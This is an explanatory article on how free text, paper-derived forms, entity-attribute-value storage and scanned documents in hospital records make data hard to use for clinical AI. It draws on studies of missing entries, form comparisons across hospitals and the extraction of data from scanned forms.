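# Free text and paper-based forms in electronic patient records as an obstacle to clinical AI

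## What a hospital patient record contains

An electronic patient record, or electronic health record, contains everything a hospital or practice has documented about one patient's care. It is stored in the hospital information system, which is usually several linked programs, such as one for orders, one for the laboratory and one for billing. Part of the record consists of numbers and of codes that staff picked from a fixed list. Much of the rest consists of scanned paper, entries in forms that imitate paper ones, and free text, which doctors and nurses type or dictate without a fixed vocabulary. AI systems that predict a complication or answer a question about a patient need data whose meaning, unit and time are clear. Free text and paper-style forms are an obstacle to clinical AI because they often leave at least one of these unclear, although clinicians have good reasons for using them.

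Hospitals arrived at this mixture in two steps. *Three Generations of Healthcare IT* (2026) describes the first as a change of medium, in which software replaced the paper chart and took over storing, retrieving and sending its contents. In the United States, the federal HITECH Act of 2009 sped this up by paying hospitals that adopted electronic records. The second step was to make the contents computable through structured entry, controlled vocabularies and exchange standards, which allowed automatic alerts, quality statistics and disease registries. Facts moved into structured fields, but much of the clinicians' reasoning and many of their intended actions stayed in free text.

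### The entries from one stay

Suppose a 70-year-old man comes to the emergency department with pneumonia and stays for six days. An admissions clerk enters his name, date of birth and insurer. A doctor types an admission note covering his complaint, earlier illnesses, the drugs he takes at home, the examination and a plan. The doctor also orders blood tests and antibiotics, and each drug order becomes a structured entry with a substance, a dose and a schedule. Laboratory analysers return numbers, each with a unit and a time. On the ward, nurses fill in forms for temperature, blood pressure, pain and the risk of falling, and write short notes for the next shift. A radiologist dictates a report on the chest X-ray. Somebody scans the letter he brought from his family doctor. On the last day, a hospital doctor writes a discharge letter to the family doctor, and then a coder (in some countries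 a doctor) turns the stay into diagnosis and procedure codes for the bill.

The university hospital in Nantes copied ten sources into one research database covering about 1.5 million patients (Karakachoff, Goronflot and colleagues, 2024, *Implementing a Biomedical Data Warehouse From Blueprint to Bedside*). Drug prescriptions were the largest source, with 248 million structured items, followed by laboratory results with 156 million, diagnosis and procedure codes with 105 million, and vital signs and body measurements with 61 million. The 905,000 radiology reports and 6.5 million consultation notes came with no structured data. Intensive care adds signals from bedside monitors, which can sample a single signal 500 times a second and produce millions of data points per patient per day (Boie, Giesa and colleagues, 2026, *Multimodal data for predictive medicine*).

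That group, at the Charité hospital in Berlin, also stresses that staff enter all this mainly to coordinate care and bill for it. Because billing happens at the end, staff may enter diagnosis codes only when the patient leaves, so the recorded time of a pneumonia diagnosis can be days after the patient developed pneumonia.

The charts on which nurses record vital signs may also contain free-text remarks, according to *Accessing and utilizing clinical and genomic data*. Conversely, *Targeted Development and Validation of Clinical Prediction Models in Secondary Care Settings* notes that a questionnaire's total score, although a number, often ends up in the middle of a letter.

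Notes and letters have some structure. Many follow a scheme such as SOAP: what the patient reports (subjective), what the clinician finds (objective), the assessment and the plan. *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing* describes a Pakistani network of cancer hospitals where the discharge summary has headings for the diagnosis during the admission, background medical problems and management. Under the headings, however, clinicians write free text. Pomares-Quimbaya, Kreuzthaler and Schulz (2019), in *Current approaches to identify sections within clinical narratives from electronic health records*, explain that free text is familiar, easy to use and lets clinicians express anything, and they think it unrealistic to force every item in a record into codes.

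Some of what clinicians write in free text has no structured field. Boie and colleagues give the example of a note that a patient's blood pressure is low, probably because of septic shock, and that the team therefore raised the dose of norepinephrine, a drug that constricts blood vessels. The tables contain the dose and the pressure, but the reasoning is only in the note. Simpler facts can also be missing from the tables. MIMIC, a widely used research data set from American intensive care units, has nearly 60,000 admissions and more than 34 notes for each. According to KnowLab's *Why bother using free-text clinical notes for research or patient care?*, the drugs a patient was taking on arrival and any earlier stroke or heart attack appear only in its notes.

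### Codes and exchange formats

Hospitals can pool coded data only if they agree on the codes and on the layout. Four standards come up again and again.

The World Health Organization maintains the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a list of diagnoses with a code for each. Countries use it for health statistics, and many hospitals use it for billing. Its eleventh revision, ICD-11, has more than 17,000 categories, and WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) counts 132 countries at some stage of introducing it. In 2025 the United States had not made it mandatory for billing, according to RACmonitor's *ICD-11 in 2025*.

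SNOMED CT is a large clinical vocabulary that gives each medical concept its own identifier. Its publisher, SNOMED International (2025), supplies it as tables of concepts, descriptions and relationships, with mappings to ICD.

The standards body HL7 publishes FHIR (pronounced "fire"), a standard format for exchanging health data between systems. Regulators in countries including the United States, Brazil and Israel require it, according to the metadata organisation Dublin Core.

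OMOP (Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership) is a standard table layout and vocabulary that lets researchers run one query on the records of many institutions. Seinen, Kors and colleagues (2025) drew the data for *Using Structured Codes and Free-Text Notes to Measure Information Complementarity* from a Dutch OMOP database with the records of 2.9 million general-practice patients.

The standards can be used together, so an ICD code can be sent in a FHIR message and then stored in an OMOP table. But they don't make the codes from different systems match. Seinen and colleagues mention that Dutch family doctors have one code, L74, for a fracture of a bone in the hand or foot, while SNOMED CT has a separate concept, 704005005, for a closed fracture of the hand. The standards also leave free text unstructured, since a FHIR message can carry a discharge letter as one long block of prose.

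### How much of the record is unstructured

Data specialists call codes and numbers in defined fields "structured" and call text, scans and images "unstructured". The best-known estimate is that 80% of the content of patient records is unstructured. *Question Answering for Electronic Health Records* (2023) gives roughly 80%, *Generative AI Models in Time-Varying Biomedical Data* (2025) repeats the figure, and Flatiron Health's *Assessing the contribution of scanned outside documents* (2023) gives "up to 80%". Other sources give more than 70% or, in *Dentistry and Interoperability*, 60%, but all of these figures are estimates mentioned in passing.

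Seinen and colleagues trace the 80% figure for unstructured medical data to business data, by way of a 2013 article by Murdoch and Detsky in the medical journal JAMA. *Intelligent framework for diagnosis of frozen shoulder*, a 2016 paper, cites Murdoch and Detsky both for a 1998 statement by the bank Merrill Lynch about business information and for the claim that the same percentage of medical information is unstructured.

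John Mancini, a former president of AIIM, a trade association for information management, tried to find the origin of the figure for how much data is unstructured. His *Deconstructing a Content Management Urban Legend* reports that the closest he came was an attribution to a 1998 report by the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand. AIIM's archive had no copy, and nobody took up his offer of a free membership for producing one. He then asked 500 senior executives for their best guess, and the average was 63%. An earlier survey, reported in TDWI's *Unstructured Data* (2007), found 31% unstructured and 22% semi-structured, but its organisers admitted that the respondents were data managers who dealt mostly with structured data. Both surveys collected respondents' impressions, and neither was about hospitals.

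How much of a patient record is unstructured depends heavily on the unit of measurement. Fortune (2017) quoted an estimate that an average hospital generates about 665 terabytes of data a year, four-fifths of it unstructured. That estimate measures storage volume and includes images and video, and a single CT scan takes up more space than thousands of notes. Counting entries gives a very different result. *Enhancing an enterprise data warehouse for research* reports more than two billion facts and more than 250 million notes at University of Florida Health, or about eight facts to a note. Because a note holds many statements and a code only one, Seinen and colleagues used software to pick out each medical concept in the Dutch notes, then compared the total with the number of structured entries. The shares in the last column of this table are calculated from the published counts.

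| Records | Structured entries | Text | Text as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nantes hospital, Karakachoff and colleagues | 543 million | 11.6 million notes | 2% |
| Dutch general practice, Seinen and colleagues | 132 million | 96 million notes | 42% |
| The same Dutch records | 132 million | 635 million concepts in the notes | 83% |
| Dutch visits for diabetes | 4.5 million | 5.3 million concepts | 54% |
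| Dutch visits for depression | 0.12 million | 1.4 million concepts | 92% |

So free text makes up 42% or 83% of the same database, depending on whether one counts notes or the concepts in them. The second figure is close to the old slogan, but it relies on extraction software that misses some concepts and invents others, and it counts a concept again each time a doctor repeats it. The setting matters as much as the unit. A diabetes check produces measurements, whereas a visit for depression produces a narrative, and the paper predicts the same contrast between intensive care and psychiatry. The amount of text is also a poor guide to how much it overlaps with the codes, although in the Dutch records only 13% of the concepts in the text had a close match among the codes.

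### Three uses of AI on the record

The oldest of the three main uses is predicting an event. A developer picks a moment, say 24 hours after admission, gathers what the record held on each past patient at that moment, and trains a model to estimate what happened next. Boie and colleagues list kidney injury and delirium after surgery, sudden drops in blood pressure, and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Such a model needs a single unit for each variable, correct times, a rule for missing values, and a clear definition of the event. Boie and colleagues consider a missing or vague outcome a bigger hurdle than missing input. Many researchers fall back on death in hospital or length of stay, which are easy to define, but doctors can rarely do anything specific in response to a prediction of either.

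Information extraction, the second use, turns statements in text into defined variables, such as "smoker: no". Researchers use it to fill a registry or find patients for a trial. It requires the dated notes and a definition strict enough to settle whether someone who quit last month counts as a smoker. It also requires a sample that people have read and labelled by hand, to measure how often the software is wrong. *Generative AI Models in Time-Varying Biomedical Data* reports that some registries still ask for a manual review of each patient's chart before final inclusion.

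The third use is answering a clinician's questions about a patient or drafting a letter. Early systems only had to find the passage in a note that contained the answer. The best-known collection of test material, emrQA, has 455,837 question-answer pairs. Most such collections for clinical text draw on discharge summaries, which are convenient because a doctor has already put the stay in order. A working system has to handle the unsorted record, and it needs every document, including scanned ones, with the author and date of each. Otherwise, a drug that a doctor stopped in March may appear in a June letter as current treatment.

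Until about 2020, researchers who trained models on whole records mostly left the text out. *Deep Representation Learning of Patient Data from Electronic Health Records (EHR)* (Si, Du and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 49 studies published up to December 2019. Each used deep learning to condense a patient's record into a set of numbers, a "patient representation", that a model could use to make predictions, and 31 of them predicted a disease. Of the 49 studies, 37 used only codes, 6 used only notes, and 6 used both. Even those six did not fully combine the two, since each used only part of one kind of data, in some cases by first reducing the notes to a handful of topics. Convenience probably explains much of the preference for codes, because a computer can use them as they stand. In 27 of the 37 code-only studies, researchers simply gave each code its own position in a long row of zeros and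 ones.

That has since changed. *Computing patient similarity based on unstructured clinical notes* (2026) represents whole patients by the text of their records, and *A scoping review of using Large Language Models* (2024) treats notes, reports and tables all as material for language models. Codes are still in use, however. *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deals with large models for the structured part of the record.

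## Forms copied from paper and stored field by field

Forms in the patient record are more structured than free text but less structured than codes. A form has labelled fields, so data specialists usually count its contents as structured, but a field can hold anything from a single number to a paragraph of prose. Many hospital forms began on paper, and the screen version often keeps the paper layout, including the line at the bottom marked "Other".

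Converting a paper form takes many small decisions. Someone creates a field for each printed question, labels it and chooses whether it will accept a tick, a number, a date, a choice from a list or typed text. Text is the easy choice because a text field, like a line on paper, accepts anything staff write. American nurses chart their observations in large grids known as flowsheets, and according to *Empowering Healthcare Practitioners with Language Models* (2025), one hospital's definition of its flowsheets can run to thousands of rows, each with a data type and, for list fields, the permitted answers. *The Golden Rule for AI Model Inputs of Nurse-Generated Data* (Rossetti, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that nurses make an average of about one entry a minute in these grids.

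Some of the paper originals are still in use. In the German survey *Is digitalization still an uncharted territory for palliative care?*, about two thirds of hospital palliative care units kept at least part of their documentation on paper. If these sheets reach the electronic record at all, they are usually scanned in.

### Label-value storage

A database designer could give each form its own table, with a column for every field and a row for every completed form. This is awkward in medicine because clinicians keep adding and changing fields, and each change means altering the table and the screens that depend on it. *Automated UMLS-Based Comparison of Medical Forms* (Dugas, Fritz and colleagues, 2013) estimates that a full hospital system has several hundred forms with about 100,000 items in total, and that the number grows by up to 6% a year, which is up to about 16 new fields a day. Nearly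 all the columns would also be empty for any one patient.

Label-value storage, known in technical papers as entity-attribute-value, avoids this by turning each form field into a row with a patient, a form, a field label, a value and a time. In an example from Anhøj's *Generic Design of Web-Based Clinical Databases* (2003), a hospital that wants to start recording phone numbers has to add a column to an ordinary table, but with label-value storage it adds one entry to a dictionary, a second table that lists the labels and their data types. Fields that nobody fills in take up no space, and the software can fetch everything about one patient from a single table. Columbia-Presbyterian Medical Center in New York had stored the records of millions of patients on this principle since the early 1990s. *Enabling flexible integration of healthcare information using the entity-attribute-value storage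 model* also recommends the design for merging data from several sources, because new kinds of information fit in without a new layout.

The drawbacks mostly affect people who want to analyse the data. A doctor looks up one patient at a time, but someone training a model needs all patients who meet certain conditions. Anhøj's example is a search for everyone whose name starts with J and who was born before 1970. In an ordinary table, the database can do this in one pass through the rows. In label-value storage, it has to find the people with the right name and those with the right birth date, then work out who is on both lists. Each further condition slows the search down.

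The simplest version of the design also stores every value as text. Text sorts character by character, so "12" comes before "2". Some systems therefore keep numbers, dates and text in separate columns or tables, but that only helps if the form's designer chose the right type for each field.

A third drawback is that label-value storage makes missing entries harder to catch. A designer can set up an ordinary table to reject a record with an empty mandatory column. Label-value storage has no separate column for each field, and a field without an entry normally has no row at all, so the programmers of the entry screen have to build in any check for missing entries themselves.

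### An admission form and its rows

Take an invented example. A woman of 78 comes to the emergency department, and a doctor opens an admission form that the hospital copied from its old paper sheet. It has five fields: reason for admission, previous illnesses, smoker, weight and other. The doctor types something into four of them, skips "smoker" and saves the form at 14:10. The database then contains these rows:

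| Patient | Form | Field label | Value | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48213 | Admission | Reason for admission | SOB | 10 March, 14:10 |
| 48213 | Admission | Previous illnesses | HF? known AF, no DM | 10 March, 14:10 |
| 48213 | Admission | Weight | approx. 70 | 10 March, 14:10 |
| 48213 | Admission | Other | stopped ramipril 2/52 ago, cough | 10 March, 14:10 |

A colleague on the ward can read this easily. The patient is short of breath (SOB). The doctor suspects heart failure (HF), knows she has atrial fibrillation (AF), an irregular heart rhythm, and has ruled out diabetes mellitus (DM). The patient stopped taking ramipril, a drug for high blood pressure and heart failure that can cause a dry cough, two weeks ago (2/52, meaning two of the year's 52 weeks).

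Software that receives the rows one at a time has much less information to work with. The weight is the simplest example. On the screen, "kg" stood to the right of the box, but it was part of the form's layout and isn't stored in the row. If the field accepts only numbers, the doctor has to enter "70", and the row doesn't show that this is an estimate. If it accepts text, the doctor can enter "approx. 70", but a program that expects a number will reject the entry or drop "approx."

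The label can also be shorter than the question the doctor saw. If the last field on the screen read "Other (allergies, recent changes in medication)" and the database keeps only "Other", the hint that the entry is probably about drugs is lost. Even small differences in wording can change what an answer means. *Large Language Model–Assisted Semiautomated Data Harmonization Pipeline*, which is about merging questionnaires from several American health studies, compares two versions of a question about skipping meals for lack of money. One asks about "you or other adults in your household" and the other only about "you", so the same person could answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. The paper also describes follow-up questions that only some respondents see, depending on an earlier answer. If 40% of those people answer "yes", that does not mean 40% of all respondents would.

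The row is also stored apart from the form's other entries. The cough could be a side effect of ramipril and the reason the patient stopped taking it. It could also be a new symptom, which together with breathlessness would support the suspicion of heart failure. If she does have heart failure, stopping ramipril may have made it worse. A doctor weighs these possibilities by looking at the whole form, but the database holds the relevant facts in three separate rows. The form column lets software put them back together. Anhøj's simplest design lacks that column, so software can't tell which of a patient's entries from the same day belong together. Turning the rows back into a readable note is a step in preparing the data.

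Exports from hospital systems can lose the grouping even where the original database had it. *Development and validation of natural language processing algorithms* reports on 13 American institutions that tried to run the same text-analysis software. Nine used Epic as their main record system, yet their templates differed between departments and over the years. Some structured assessment forms unexpectedly arrived as plain text, and at one site the transfer to the research database had removed tables and line breaks.

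Whole documents can also lose their context. *Configurable Clinical Information Extraction with Agentic RAG* (2026) describes an AI system that searches the documents of a hospital with a large FHIR repository. Details of a document's hospital stay, author and links to other documents were often missing, or so rarely filled in that the system could not filter by them. The hospital's clinicians manage without these details because they know how it works. The paper's hypothesis is that the gaps exist because hospitals built their record systems for billing.

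Finally, the row may not show which version of the form the doctor used. If a hospital's "smoker" field offered "yes" and "no" until last year and now offers "never", "former" and "current", a woman who gave up smoking in 1995 would probably have been recorded as "no" before and would be "former" now. In *ODMSummary*, Storck, Krumm and Dugas (2016) compared four versions of one German form and found a total score in only the first three. The answer choices for an item on the movement disorder dystonia also differed between versions. Rossetti and colleagues write that removing an old field from a flowsheet is harder than adding a new one, so outdated fields stay in the templates and the same measurement can appear in several places. They advise researchers to ask nurses where they enter an item and then trace that field from the screen to the database table.

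### What a blank field means

The patient's record has no row for smoking status. She may never have smoked, and the doctor saw no need to record a "no". She may have been too breathless to answer. Or the emergency department may already have noted that she smokes, so the doctor didn't type it again.

These cases need different treatment. If the answer is in another document, a program may be able to find it. If nobody asked the question, cleaning the data won't produce an answer. *Can Prenatal Services Learn from Pregnancy Outcomes?*, a study of 16 years of maternity records, similarly distinguishes between information that never existed, information that nobody measured and information that nobody wrote down. For example, a baby's response to labour doesn't exist if there was no labour. The study also distinguishes an empty field from one that is absent altogether. The export it analysed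 had no field for the Apgar score at five minutes, a standard rating of a newborn's condition, so reminding midwives to fill in their forms would not have helped.

Rossetti and colleagues give reasons from nursing practice why a missing entry doesn't mean missing care. A nurse who has just treated one patient may have to spend the next hour with another whose heart has stopped, and nothing in the first patient's record explains the gap. Some flowsheet fields appear only after a particular answer in another field, so a nurse who never sees the right box types the information somewhere else as free text. In some hospitals, nurses chart only abnormal findings and a blank means "normal", while in others they must confirm each normal finding and a blank means that nobody has confirmed it. Both kinds of hospital may use the same software, and the exported data may not show which rule applied.

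People answering a yes/no question on paper often mark only the "yes". *Early detection of oral cancer* describes 4,163 assessment sheets from German dentists. On the question about referral or further treatment, the dentists ticked "yes" for 99 patients and hardly ever ticked "no", so the great majority of sheets had no answer. The researchers' data-entry checks filled in the missing answers automatically, presumably as "no". That is probably right in most cases, since a dentist who refers a patient has a reason to tick the box. But afterwards nobody can tell the few ticked "no" answers from the many that the software supplied.

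The German emergency-medicine study *Variation in prehospital ACS care within a single city* took the opposite approach, with a rule set in advance that a treatment step without an entry would be classed as "not documented". It counted an electrocardiogram only if the emergency doctor had recorded it in a tick box or in the text. To judge whether patients who needed morphine received it, the study left out those without a pain score instead of assuming that they had no pain. This avoids inventing answers, but the results then depend partly on how diligently each ambulance base filled in its forms. The paper names this as a central concern because the bases used different forms.

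Diagnosis fields have the same weakness. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* points out that structured records rarely show that a doctor looked for a disease and did not find it, so researchers treat everyone without the code as free of the disease. The paper distinguishes a "strong no", backed by good information about the patient, from a "weak no", which may only mean that nobody looked. In the invented form, "no DM" is an explicit denial, and it is in the record only because the field accepted free text. If the hospital replaced the field with a tick box for each illness, the diabetes box would be empty, like the boxes for illnesses nobody asked about.

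Records can be unclear even when every field is filled in. An audit of 27 records of asthma patients, *Completeness and Interpretability of Inpatient Pharmacist Documentation*, found a "yes" or "no" in every medication field, but the answers did not show whether the patient was still taking a drug, in what form or at the same time as others. In the free-text field, a problem the pharmacist had checked and excluded looked the same as one the pharmacist had never considered. Mandatory fields can even add false information. Rossetti and colleagues describe fields that block the next screen until the nurse enters something, even if none of the choices fits the patient.

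Blank fields can be informative for a predictive model, but they are easy to misread. If doctors skip the smoking question when a patient is too ill to talk, the patients without an answer will include many of the sickest, and a model that treats a blank as "non-smoker" may associate not smoking with higher risk. Models can also be designed to make use of such recording patterns. Rossetti and colleagues report that when nurses are worried about a patient, they record observations more often, at unusual times and in optional fields, and that these habits can predict a deterioration up to 48 hours before the vital signs change. In a randomised trial by members of the same group, an early-warning score that used these signals reduced deaths, sepsis and length of stay.

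### One box for everything

Designers often try to organise free text by splitting it into separate boxes, such as one for the family history and another for the examination. *SemClinBr* (Oliveira, Peters and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of Portuguese clinical notes built to train language software. Most of the material came from a group of Brazilian hospitals, which supplied about 2.1 million entries on some 554,000 patients, written between 2013 and 2018. The hospitals' software had eight text boxes for each entry: main complaint, history of the disease, past history, family history, physical examination, suspected diagnosis, initial plan and observations.

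Most of the clinicians typed everything into the history-of-disease box and left the other seven empty. The paper doesn't report how many did so, or why. Typing in one box is quicker than clicking through eight, and some details fit more than one box. A mother's early heart attack, for example, may be both family history and the reason the patient is worried. The researchers joined the contents of all eight boxes into one text per entry.

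When the family-history field in this database is empty, the family history has usually been written elsewhere. A developer who expected to find it only in its own column would wrongly conclude that hardly any Brazilian patients had a family history worth recording. Despite its label, the history-of-disease field may also include the examination and the plan, and a program that searches it for a current diagnosis may pick up a relative's illness.

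### How far hospitals' forms agree

If every hospital designs its own forms, a model trained on one hospital's fields may have few of the same fields available at the next. Researchers at the University of Münster and their partners have measured these differences for several diseases by comparing blank forms. They transcribe each form into a common file format that clinical trials use for their questionnaires. A medical expert then gives each item a code from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), an American collection that links more than 160 medical vocabularies, and a program counts the codes that two forms share.

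The codes make it possible to match items with different names, even in different languages. Dugas and colleagues distinguish four degrees of agreement. Two items are identical if name, concept and permitted answers are the same. They match if only the names differ, as with "birth date" and "date of birth". They are similar if the concept is the same but the answers differ, for example when one form gives creatinine, a blood value for kidney function, in mg/dl and the other in mmol/l. All other pairs count as different. Researchers can pool data from identical or matching items directly but have to convert similar ones first. In a small test, an expert compared two surgical forms with 21 and 31 items by hand and got the same result as the program.

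The table shows the overlaps in studies of three diseases.

| Forms compared | Concepts in each | Shared | Share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute coronary syndrome, Dresden and Magdeburg (highest of six pairs) | 110 and 114 | 53 | 48% and 46% |
| Acute coronary syndrome, Bremen and Münster (lowest of six pairs) | 111 and 101 | 37 | 33% and 37% |
| Stroke, acute hospitals and rehabilitation | 537 and 475 | 147 | 27% and 31% |
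| Stroke, acute hospitals and registries | 537 and 206 | 100 | 19% and 49% |
| Acute myeloid leukaemia, Bochum and Münster | 112 and 138 | 106 | 95% and 77% |

Kentgen, Varghese and colleagues (2019), in *Common Data Elements for Acute Coronary Syndrome*, studied the forms for patients with a heart attack or threatened heart attack. They collected everything that went into the record at the university hospitals of Dresden, Magdeburg and Münster and at a hospital in Bremen. Each hospital recorded between 101 and 114 concepts, but the four had only 32 in common, mostly basic items such as name, date of birth, admission date, diagnosis, blood pressure, heart rate and creatinine. The hospitals' forms also had little in common with the European and American data standards for the disease. Kentgen and colleagues mainly blame the many free-text fields. A research form has separate items for a drug's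 dose, its timing and the reasons against giving it, while a hospital form has a single box headed "Medication list".

*Common Data Elements for Meaningful Stroke Documentation in Routine Care and Clinical Research* (Berenspöhler, Minnerup and colleagues, 2021) draws on forms from 15 sources, including two German hospitals and one French one. About two thirds of the 1,051 concepts appeared only once. Forms from acute hospitals and rehabilitation had few concepts in common, which affects patients directly because many of them move from one to the other. Some of the difference is justified, since a rehabilitation clinic has to record problems with attention and an acute hospital needs the electrocardiogram. The study did not compare the three hospitals with one another, so it has no figures comparable to those for coronary syndrome. The hospital forms also contained many general free-text boxes.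 Where a registry has tick boxes for high blood pressure and atrial fibrillation, a hospital may have one text field for pre-existing conditions.

Leukaemia is the exception. Holz, Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Core Data Elements in Acute Myeloid Leukemia*, found that 106 of the 112 concepts from the university hospital in Bochum also appeared in Münster. The differences were minor, such as tests for hepatitis A and C. So hospitals that design their forms independently can still record nearly the same things. Agreement is easier for this disease because doctors are supposed to treat all these patients within studies, and much of the documentation consists of laboratory values that every hospital needs.

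The method may also account for some of the difference. Besides forms, Holz and colleagues used 11 discharge letters from the two hospitals, and physicians picked out the medical concepts by hand. The coronary and stroke studies coded each free-text box by its heading, regardless of what doctors typed into it. Münster took part in both the coronary and the leukaemia comparison, sharing at most 46% of its concepts with another hospital in the first and 77% in the second. It is impossible to tell from the published figures how much of that gap comes from the disease and how much from reading the letters.

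### What a comparison by concept misses

Coding only the headings hides agreement that a reader would see. In the invented form, "previous illnesses" would count as one concept. A neighbouring hospital with tick boxes for heart failure, atrial fibrillation and diabetes would have three others, so the overlap would be zero, although both hospitals had recorded the same facts about the same woman. Berenspöhler and colleagues acknowledge that their method missed information and overlaps for this reason, so hospitals probably agree more on what they record than the percentages suggest. For an AI system that needs the same fields in every hospital, however, the low figures are the relevant ones, because it cannot use the information in the text box until somebody extracts it.

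Blank forms also don't show how staff use them. A comparison of blank forms would have counted the Brazilian system's fields for family history and physical examination, although both were mostly empty. Two hospitals with identical forms can have very different data if the nurses at one of them record only abnormal findings.

UMLS has several nearly identical codes for the date of discharge, so the coder has to pick one. The two coders in the leukaemia study disagreed over whether to give a platelet count the code for the blood cells or the code for the measurement. If coders choose differently and nobody notices, one concept is treated as two. Some items have no suitable code. Kentgen and colleagues found none for "door-to-balloon time", the interval between a heart-attack patient's arrival and the reopening of the artery, although German hospitals report it as a measure of quality. About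 2% of their items had no code, and the program leaves such items out of the comparison.

Forms can also record the same thing at different levels of detail. One coronary form has separate fields for the heart-damage proteins troponin I and troponin T, another has just "troponin", and a third has "elevated cardiac markers". A doctor sees that these fields belong together, but an exact comparison of codes does not connect them. The comparison can also wrongly match fields, because both versions of the question about skipping meals could reasonably receive the same code even though their answers mean different things.

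Coding by hand is slow, and since 2025 language models have taken over part of the work. *Semi-Automated pipeline to accelerate multi-site flowsheet alignment and concept mapping* (2025) compared the flowsheets of two American health organisations, with 31,255 fields in acute care and 27,012 in intensive care. The study kept each field together with the name of its template, which restores some of the context that a bare label lacks. Where the names did not match outright, a language model turned each field, and each concept in a nursing vocabulary, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the software proposed the concepts with the closest numbers. The method aligned 63% of the fields when only the closest concept counted and 96.5% when any of the three closest did, though a person still has to choose among the three. The study also judged the mapping by whether it was consistent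 within the vocabulary's hierarchy, which is a weaker test than checking each field against an expert's answer. The software works from the names of fields and templates, so it can establish that two hospitals both have a field for "Other", but not that one of them uses it to record why a patient stopped taking ramipril.

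## Scanned and handwritten forms

When a hospital scans a paper form, it adds a picture of the form to the patient record. A doctor can read the picture, but a search for "smoker" won't find the ticked box. Most scans remain only pictures. At the University of Texas clinics in Houston, 1,204 patients aged 50 or over had a scanned Mini-Cog, a short test for cognitive impairment, in 2025. Staff had entered the result in structured fields for only 0.5% of them, according to Hsu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models*.

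### From page image to data

To turn a scanned form into data, software has to find the layout, read the characters, detect the ticked boxes, match each answer to its question and convert the result to a standard format. Werlitz, Kleybolte and colleagues (2025), in *From Proprietary Printed Forms to Standardized Digital Exchange Formats*, built a separate component for almost every step. They worked with the care transition record of the university hospital in Augsburg, a form that goes with patients who move to another institution.

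An image-recognition model first maps the layout by drawing a rectangle around every section, table, label and box on the page. This goes wrong when a section runs over a page break, the scanner has cut off an edge, or the page is upside down.

Optical character recognition (OCR) then turns the pixels inside each rectangle into letters. Werlitz and colleagues used Tesseract, a free program that works well on clean print but poorly on handwriting, blur and smudged ink.

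Tick boxes need their own method because a tick isn't a letter. The Augsburg software sharpens the image, converts it to pure black and white and measures how much of the box is dark. It may therefore miss a faint tick, and it can't detect a tick next to the box or tell that a tick has been crossed out. *Computer vision digitization of smartphone images of anesthesia paper health records* (2024) describes a model trained on examples in which marks beside a box were labelled as ticks if the clinician had evidently meant that box. The model learned to use the area around the box as well.

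Software usually connects answers to questions by position, matching each text field to the label next to it. Rows of checkboxes are harder because a box may belong to the word on its left or right. In *Unchecked and Overlooked*, Turski, Chiliński and Borchmann (2025) showed OpenAI's GPT-4o a form with "Master's" ticked as the minimum level of education, and the model answered "Bachelor's".

Finally, the software converts the answers to a standard format. In Augsburg, this is a German format for nursing handovers that builds on FHIR. The answers can then go into label-value storage like any other entry. The conversion fails if staff have used a code that the form doesn't explain. *From Handwriting to Structured Data* (Pather, Fouché and colleagues, 2026) describes South African maternity records in which staff write "1" for someone who smokes, "2" for someone who used to and "3" for someone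 who doesn't. A program that lacked this key would store the number without its meaning.

### One model for the whole page

Vision-language models take an image and a written instruction and answer in text, so one model can do most of these steps at once. The developer supplies the page and a list of fields, and the model fills in the fields.

*A Multimodal Pipeline for Clinical Data Extraction* (Schäfer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) compares OCR with a vision-language model on 387 reports of transfusion reactions from a German university hospital. Staff there still use paper because they can stick the labels for the patient and the blood product onto it. Each report offers up to 24 findings and 13 suspected diagnoses to tick. OCR, combined with a program that picked the most similar category name, reached an average accuracy of 85.2%, and the vision-language model reached 92.0%. On 24 forms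 with faint, corrected or ambiguous marks, the model read 21 correctly and OCR 16. The hospital had added categories to the form over eight years, so the researchers had to extend the list of permitted answers. They did not test either method on handwritten remarks, which appeared on about 10% of the reports.

A vision-language model can use the rest of the page to interpret a faint mark, but the surrounding text can also mislead it. Turski and colleagues tested ten models on 579 questions about tick boxes in 88 documents. The best model scored 83.2 out of 100, compared with 97.5 for people. Some models listed every option on the form, ticked or not, and others inferred the answer from the wording rather than the box.

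Those models date from early 2025 or before. In the more recent *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 77.8 out of 100 on forms and Gemini 4 Argon scored 77.2. A single serious error, such as a wrong value, takes off at least ten points however much of the page is right, so the scores are not percentages of correct fields. The core of the test is 500 pages of government forms from 30 countries, so it is weak evidence of how well the models read medical shorthand. The researchers work for LlamaIndex, whose own software came first overall.

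### Ten test forms in Augsburg

Data protection law made it hard for Werlitz and colleagues to train on real patients' forms, so they wrote a program to generate synthetic ones. It used 200 rows of anonymised patient data and invented names to produce 10,000 images of the form's first page. They trained the layout model on 60% of the images, validated it on 20% and tested it on the remaining 20%. A field counted as correct only if its text and position matched exactly. Accuracy on the synthetic forms was 97%.

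Hospital staff then made ten more forms in the hospital's own software, and accuracy fell to 85%. The paper calls these forms "real-world data", but the patients on them were invented too. The drop shows that the generator had not reproduced everything the hospital's software prints, such as information that runs over a page break. The test doesn't measure how well the system would read forms that nurses had filled in during a busy shift, and it covers only the first page of one hospital's form. With only ten forms, one complete failure would lower the average by about ten points.

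### Redesigned forms in Kenya

Many Kenyan hospitals have no electronic patient record, and records officers copy figures from paper by hand. Tuti, Okech and colleagues (2026), in *Using a novel hybrid AI-based paper-to-digital pipeline*, worked with nurses, doctors and records officers to redesign three newborn forms before trying to digitise them. The new layout, fonts and printed alignment marks make the forms easy to scan. Eight hospitals used the redesigned forms from November 2024 to May 2025. Of the 7,118 newborns admitted, 91% had at least one of the forms in their file, and 1,615 clinicians filled them in.

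The researchers trained the software, a fairly simple image classifier, on forms from seven hospitals and tested it on forms from the eighth, repeating this until each hospital had served as the test. For tick boxes it reached an F1 score of 98.9%, a measure that combines precision (the share of reported ticks that are real) and recall (the share of real ticks that the software finds). It read 95.7% of the handwritten fields exactly. The researchers call these fields "free text", but they hold entries such as temperature, blood sugar, age and weight. Training took only about 400 forms for tick boxes and considerably more for handwriting.

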